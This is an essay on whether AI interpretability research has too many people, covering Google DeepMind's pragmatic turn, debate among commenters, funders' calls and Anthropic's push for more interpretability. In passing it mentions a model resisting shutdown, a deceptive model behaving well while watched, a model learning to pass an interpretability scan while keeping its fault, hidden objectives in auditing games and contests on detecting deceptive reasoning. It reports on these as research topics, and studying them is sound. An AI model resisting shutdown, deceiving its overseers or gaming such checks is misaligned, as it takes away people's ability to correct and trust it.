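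This is a good example of skills carrying over, but it involved an experienced team at a leading company. It is weaker evidence about whether a trainee who has spent three months on interpretability would be useful in evaluations. Google DeepMind also concedes that safety researchers who like empirical science have historically been more likely to choose interpretability, so they may already have had some of their skill at designing experiments when they arrived. If so, they would have brought the same skill to control research without working on interpretability first.

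The team's definition of its subject has changed too. It used to study models' internals in order to understand their behaviour. Now its scope covers any work that either uses the internals or aims at understanding:

| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Finding out how a model recalls a fact | Monitoring for misuse with probes |
| Doesn't use the internals | Finding out from the chain of thought why a model resisted shutdown | Ordinary machine learning |

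The team used to work only in the top left cell. It now covers every cell except the bottom right one. It says that this new scope is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter much.

A headcount could miss a large change in what researchers work on. Suppose half of a 20-person interpretability team switches from training sparse autoencoders to testing how prompt wording affects a model's behaviour. McAleese would still count 20 interpretability researchers, because he gives each organisation a single label, but half of them would be doing work that an evaluations team could also do.

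For people already in the field, the pragmatic turn may be better than leaving. They keep their colleagues, their mentors and much of what they know, and can still move to a more neglected problem. Part of the dispute then becomes about what interpretability researchers should work on, rather than how many there should be. Google DeepMind says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Its impression is that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science, and it would like the next researcher to be more pragmatic.

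Newcomers still have to choose a field. A broader and more obviously useful kind of interpretability could attract people who would otherwise have joined an evaluations or control team. They might do similar work in either place, but they would learn it from interpretability mentors and fill places in interpretability streams. Some mentors also still offer more ambitious work. For summer 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, ran a MATS stream on a systematic, theoretical way to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour.

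### Whether pragmatic interpretability is a trap

One critic thinks the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of two other approaches. Its researchers do the extra work of examining a model's internals, but they compete with people who use simpler methods. If only the projects that beat a baseline survive, researchers may stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model.

The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. It can describe thoughts that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a particular description. The tool could be useful without explaining how the model works. The critic would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a chosen measure of safety.

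Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In Anthropic's auditing game, for example, teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Researchers can also use their explanation of a model to predict what a small change to a prompt will do, then check the prediction. If they try simple methods first, they take on the extra work only when those methods have failed.

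That works for researchers who are willing to prompt a model instead of studying its internals when prompting would answer the question. Trainees may find it harder, particularly if they chose interpretability because they wanted to study internals.

### Whether researchers have given up

A commenter named Richard objected to Google DeepMind's approach for a different reason. He thought that asking which work will have the most impact within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

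The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway because it is enjoyable. The DeepMind team's rules also aren't the only way to do useful work. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, for example, tends to follow its curiosity and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover, and few trainees have either advantage.

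Richard's broader complaint was that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve alignment. He mentioned evaluations, frightening demonstrations of what models can do, and work on legislation, and said that everyone "sure seems to have given up". He later explained that this part of his comment wasn't mainly about pragmatic interpretability, which he considered more principled. But he feared that pragmatic interpretability too could shift from understanding models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

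Another commenter, Rohin, replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that many people in AI safety think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk. He accepted that this work could do harm, but expected it to do much more good than harm. Someone else didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought gradual work could still greatly reduce the risk.

In reply, Richard distinguished engineering, which might make models safer without explaining why, from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He said he didn't believe everyone would die without that understanding, but he didn't want to rely on luck. He considered mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, to be almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good". He was unsure whether evaluations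 and most governance work helped on balance.

If Richard is right, MATS was wrong to move places from interpretability to evaluations, as was Nanda's team to move its people away from basic research. If Rohin is right, both moves could be improvements, depending on how many people already do each kind of work and how much one more person would add. A third commenter thought AGI was too close for technical research to be the priority, and wanted interpretability researchers to consider moving into policy and activism to gain more time.

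## How funders and AI companies have responded

Funders were asking for practical uses of interpretability before Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is by far the largest funder of AI safety. In 2021 it wanted researchers to reverse-engineer neural networks, but by early 2025 it wanted them to show that looking inside a model beats simpler methods at a useful task. No funder calls interpretability as a whole overcrowded in the calls for proposals below, and the head of Anthropic wants many more people to join the field.

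### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2021 and 2025

In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in four research directions: interpretability, measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI systems truthful. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years.

In the interpretability part, Chris Olah (2021) argued that testing catches the safety problems people think to test for, while catching the rest may require reading a network as an engineer reads code. His "aspirational goal" was to reverse-engineer any modern network in full, which he acknowledged was far off. The best-understood model, an image classifier called InceptionV1, was about 30% reverse-engineered by number of neurons, and the largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters. He wanted people to find more features and circuits, scale the approach to larger models, and deal with neurons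 that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing, to that last problem.

The call led to $14,459,002 in grants across all the directions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Six of the 24 named recipients, including David Bau and Princeton's Ruth Fong, appear to have won grants for interpretability, though they did not necessarily receive a quarter of the money. Bau later received another $562,128 over two years to study large language models, and his group is now one of the ten interpretability organisations on McAleese's list.

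Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was much larger, with roughly $40 million to spend over five months and 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight favourite areas with a star and three areas that had a high bar with a dagger. Seven of the 21 areas were about making models more transparent, but only one of these had a star, and one had a dagger. Four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, which included control evaluations, had stars. Open Philanthropy advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star, which gave people who could also work in other areas a reason not to choose interpretability.

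The starred transparency area was applying "white-box" techniques, which use a model's internals. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, lists tasks such as steering a model's behaviour, finding inputs that make it misbehave, and getting it to show its full abilities in an evaluation. Applicants had to compare their methods with the strongest available black-box baselines. The guide's example is a study that steered a model with sparse autoencoder features to reduce bias and did no better than prompt engineering. Open Philanthropy also wanted to know why such methods fail.

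The two calls compare as follows:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability's place | One of 4 directions | 7 of 21 areas, one of them a favourite |
| Goal for full-size models | Reverse-engineer them in full | Use partial understanding for practical tasks |
| Models designed to be easy to interpret | Acceptable if they perform as well and are as easy to train | High bar |
| Size of grants | Up to $1 million | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
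| Total, all topics | $14.5 million awarded | About $40 million planned |

Open Philanthropy still wanted people to do basic research by reverse-engineering small networks in full. This was partly because it worried that the field might rely too heavily on one example, the network Nanda had reverse-engineered to see how it did modular addition, and on that network's close relatives.

### The nearest thing to a complaint about crowding

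Open Philanthropy noted that many researchers were already modifying sparse autoencoders, and said it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". It therefore preferred substantially new techniques to small changes that improve a score. This concern about crowding is a reason to work on another part of interpretability rather than to leave the field.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the topic with the dagger, designing more transparent models, had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", which sounds a lot like Nanda's complaint about nerd-sniping. It added that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from the others. The experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed at about the same time were less discouraging, and ranked the closest topic on the survey's list, changing pretraining to make models easier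 to interpret, well above feature and circuit analysis.

A change in grants doesn't show why the funder made it. Open Philanthropy could have lowered the priority of most interpretability topics because they had enough people, because it found the results disappointing, or because it expected AI companies to pay for the work. It also said that the list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank research by importance. Grants also depend on the applications a funder receives. A funder that prefers control may still give most of its money to interpretability if it receives 50 good applications for interpretability and five for control.

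Interpretability's share of funding can also fall while the amount it receives rises. Suppose, using invented percentages, that it received 25% of the $14.5 million in 2022 and 10% of the $40 million in 2025. Its share would have fallen by more than half, but its funding would have risen from about $3.6 million to $4 million. The smaller share would therefore do little to reassure someone who thinks the field has too many people.

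### Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Alignment Project

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, issued a call for proposals devoted to interpretability. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, and said that a successful pilot might lead to a much larger investment. Every project had to concern deceptive behaviour in language models. The foundation wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to the model's weights, and it ruled out projects that train sparse autoencoders without testing whether they help with monitoring or steering. It was also interested in negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability.

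Schmidt Sciences' interpretability programme includes a contest similar to Anthropic's auditing game. Its *AI Interpretability* describes red teams and blue teams competing over whether anyone can detect a model's deceptive reasoning. The blue teams are not told what to look for. The programme supports people in universities and non-profits, some of whom would presumably do ordinary machine learning research without it.

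Schmidt Sciences (2026) also invited proposals on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI, with grants of up to $5 million, five times the maximum in its interpretability call. A researcher with a large project and flexible interests might well prefer the broader call.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported in 2025 that the UK government's new fund, the Alignment Project, would support interpretability alongside alignment and control. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute, or about £450,000 each on average. It is unclear how much of this went to interpretability.

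The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of the fund's research questions are about scalable oversight and debate, and that the institute wants to cover other areas in the same detail. Such a list may mostly reflect who works at the funder, so newcomers could be misled if they read it as a ranking of the world's needs.

AI companies also fund outside research. Anthropic is among the project's backers, and OpenAI announced a $7.5 million commitment in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, saying it wanted to support independent research and ideas that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

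### The expansion of 2026

These sums are small next to Coefficient Giving's current spending. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field. Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected spending for most of the main funders. Its figures, many of them guesses, total about $1.8 billion for 2026, and Coefficient accounts for more than half. Coefficient's view of interpretability therefore matters a great deal, but Coefficient hasn't broken down its total by research topic.

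Its largest recent grants went mainly to other kinds of work. Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Even if each researcher cost $1 million a year including computing (an invented and rather high figure), that would pay for 35 people, more than three times McAleese's count for the whole field. If Redwood can hire enough people, the grant could change the relative sizes of control and interpretability faster than MATS could by adjusting its mix of mentors.

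The biggest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution drew its researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which McAleese counted as an interpretability organisation. If he repeated his count and labelled Resolution as theory, his interpretability total would no longer include the eight people he had listed at Timaeus, even if they were still doing the same research.

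Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its impact. If so, the shortage has shifted from money towards people. An extra interpretability grant may then take little funding from other fields but a good deal of staff, because the grantee has to hire somebody.

Funders also need technical people. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows as junior grantmakers on a team that made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. An interpretability researcher who can distinguish good proposals from those that only look good might contribute more in grantmaking than in another interpretability project, especially since Open Philanthropy had doubted its ability to judge some of the proposals.

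### Amodei's call for more interpretability

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for expanding interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how models work. A model that has learned to deceive people may behave well whenever they look, so its behaviour is poor evidence of its aims. Developers find jailbreaks only by trying them, but someone who understood a model's internals might be able to block whole classes of them at once. He also thinks interpretability is the most likely source of clear evidence of dangerous intentions, if they exist, and that such evidence might settle a debate in which each side now finds the other's arguments hard to believe.

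Amodei's long-term aim is something like an MRI scan for AI. Developers would scan a model for faults, try to fix them through training, then scan it again. He compares the scan to a test set, the data engineers hold back from training to get a fair check of the result. A model trained directly to produce a clean scan might learn to pass the scan while keeping the fault. Amodei therefore advises companies to be very hesitant about training on interpretability results, and to avoid consulting the scan too often in one training run.

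Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but the company's audits in 2026 missed the severe misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents.

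Whether more people could close the gap depends on how progress grows with the size of the field. Suppose interpretability had to fit five years of work into two and a half, and so double its yearly progress, starting from McAleese's 122 people:

| If yearly progress grows with | People needed to double it |
|---|---|
| The number of researchers | 244 |
| The square root of that number | 488 |
| Its logarithm | About 15,000 |

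The first two are possible with the money now available, but the third isn't, at least not with human researchers. That doesn't defeat Amodei's argument, because he thinks every advance helps somewhat and complete success isn't necessary. But under logarithmic returns, recruitment would be a slow way to win his race. He also wants export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use for interpretability research before building the most powerful systems.

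He said Google DeepMind and OpenAI should put more resources into interpretability. He also wanted academics and independent researchers to join, since much of the work needs little computing power, and he thought neuroscientists in particular should consider it. He wanted governments to set light rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He didn't think governments should require interpretability scans yet, because nobody knew what to put in such a law.

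Many of these people would be new to AI safety, so Amodei could be right about them even if Nanda is right to send undecided newcomers elsewhere. But Amodei also said it was "an ideal time to join the field" and advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, without comparing interpretability with other safety research. A student on an AI safety course could easily take this as advice to specialise in interpretability.

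Anthropic also has a stake in interpretability. It made the field central to its work from the start and has invested in interpretability startups. Amodei said openly that the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, particularly in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require a lender to explain a refusal. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. He would therefore have reasons to want more interpretability researchers even if the field were crowded, though this doesn't make his safety argument wrong.

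### Whether commercial money enlarges the pool

Investors have also funded interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability company on McAleese's list, raised $50 million in 2025, more than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas of its call that year. The Alignment Project has also tried to attract companies. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* lists funding of $100,000 for a very early company and up to $1–2 million for others.

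Investors who want a return probably wouldn't have given their money to a non-profit working on AI control, so their investment adds to the total budget for interpretability without taking much from other safety research. It is less clear whether the researchers it pays for would otherwise have worked on other safety problems.

Using the same invented values as before, a researcher adds 1 unit a year in interpretability and 4 in scalable oversight. Suppose a startup hires 20 people, and half of their work helps safety while the rest helps customers explain loan decisions or improve their models, so each person adds half a unit a year. Twelve of them come from outside AI safety, six from interpretability non-profits and two from oversight. Together the 20 hires add 10 units a year to safety, but the eight who left safety jobs would have added 14 by staying (6 in interpretability and 8 in oversight).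 The result is a net loss of 4 units a year, even though most of the hires are new to safety.

That assumes nobody fills the eight empty posts. If equally good people from outside the field filled them all, safety would gain the full 10 units. MATS turns away many applicants, so junior posts should be fairly easy to fill, but senior researchers are scarce. A startup could therefore enlarge the pool by training beginners, or shrink it by hiring six experienced supervisors who might otherwise have trained several newcomers each.

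Funders seem to think companies compete with non-profits for the same people. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to attract top talent. Resolution pays much more than non-profits and universities usually do, though it can't match the equity leading AI companies offer. Coefficient also believes that many staff at those companies would have more impact by starting their own projects, and has launched Project Tailwind, a programme to find and fund founders.

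Small grants have sometimes helped people stay in interpretability long enough to become established. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $25,000 grant that its donors' representatives gave Joseph Bloom in 2023, after he had worked independently for six months. The grant paid for another six months, during which he released a widely used software library for sparse autoencoders. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Neuronpedia, which got its first $2,500 at about the same time, began as a game and became a set of tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use.

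Manifund chose these examples while raising money, so they don't show how often such grants succeed. Bloom was already in the field, so his case is better evidence that a grant can keep someone there than that it can recruit them. Manifund values its early $143,000 for Timaeus at $7.6 million because Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which won $160 million. That valuation measures the organisation's success in attracting later funding, which may have little to do with how much its research has reduced the risk from AI.

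The most useful missing information is what grant recipients would have done without the money. Funders could investigate this by asking applicants who narrowly won a grant, and those who narrowly missed one, what they are working on two years later. If most of those who missed out are still in interpretability, the grants probably paid for work that would have happened anyway. If they have gone back to image generators or brain research, the grants were bringing new people into AI safety. If they are working on AI control or evaluations, the grants were drawing people away from other safety work. Startups could do much the same with candidates they nearly hired, though they have less reason to publish the results.
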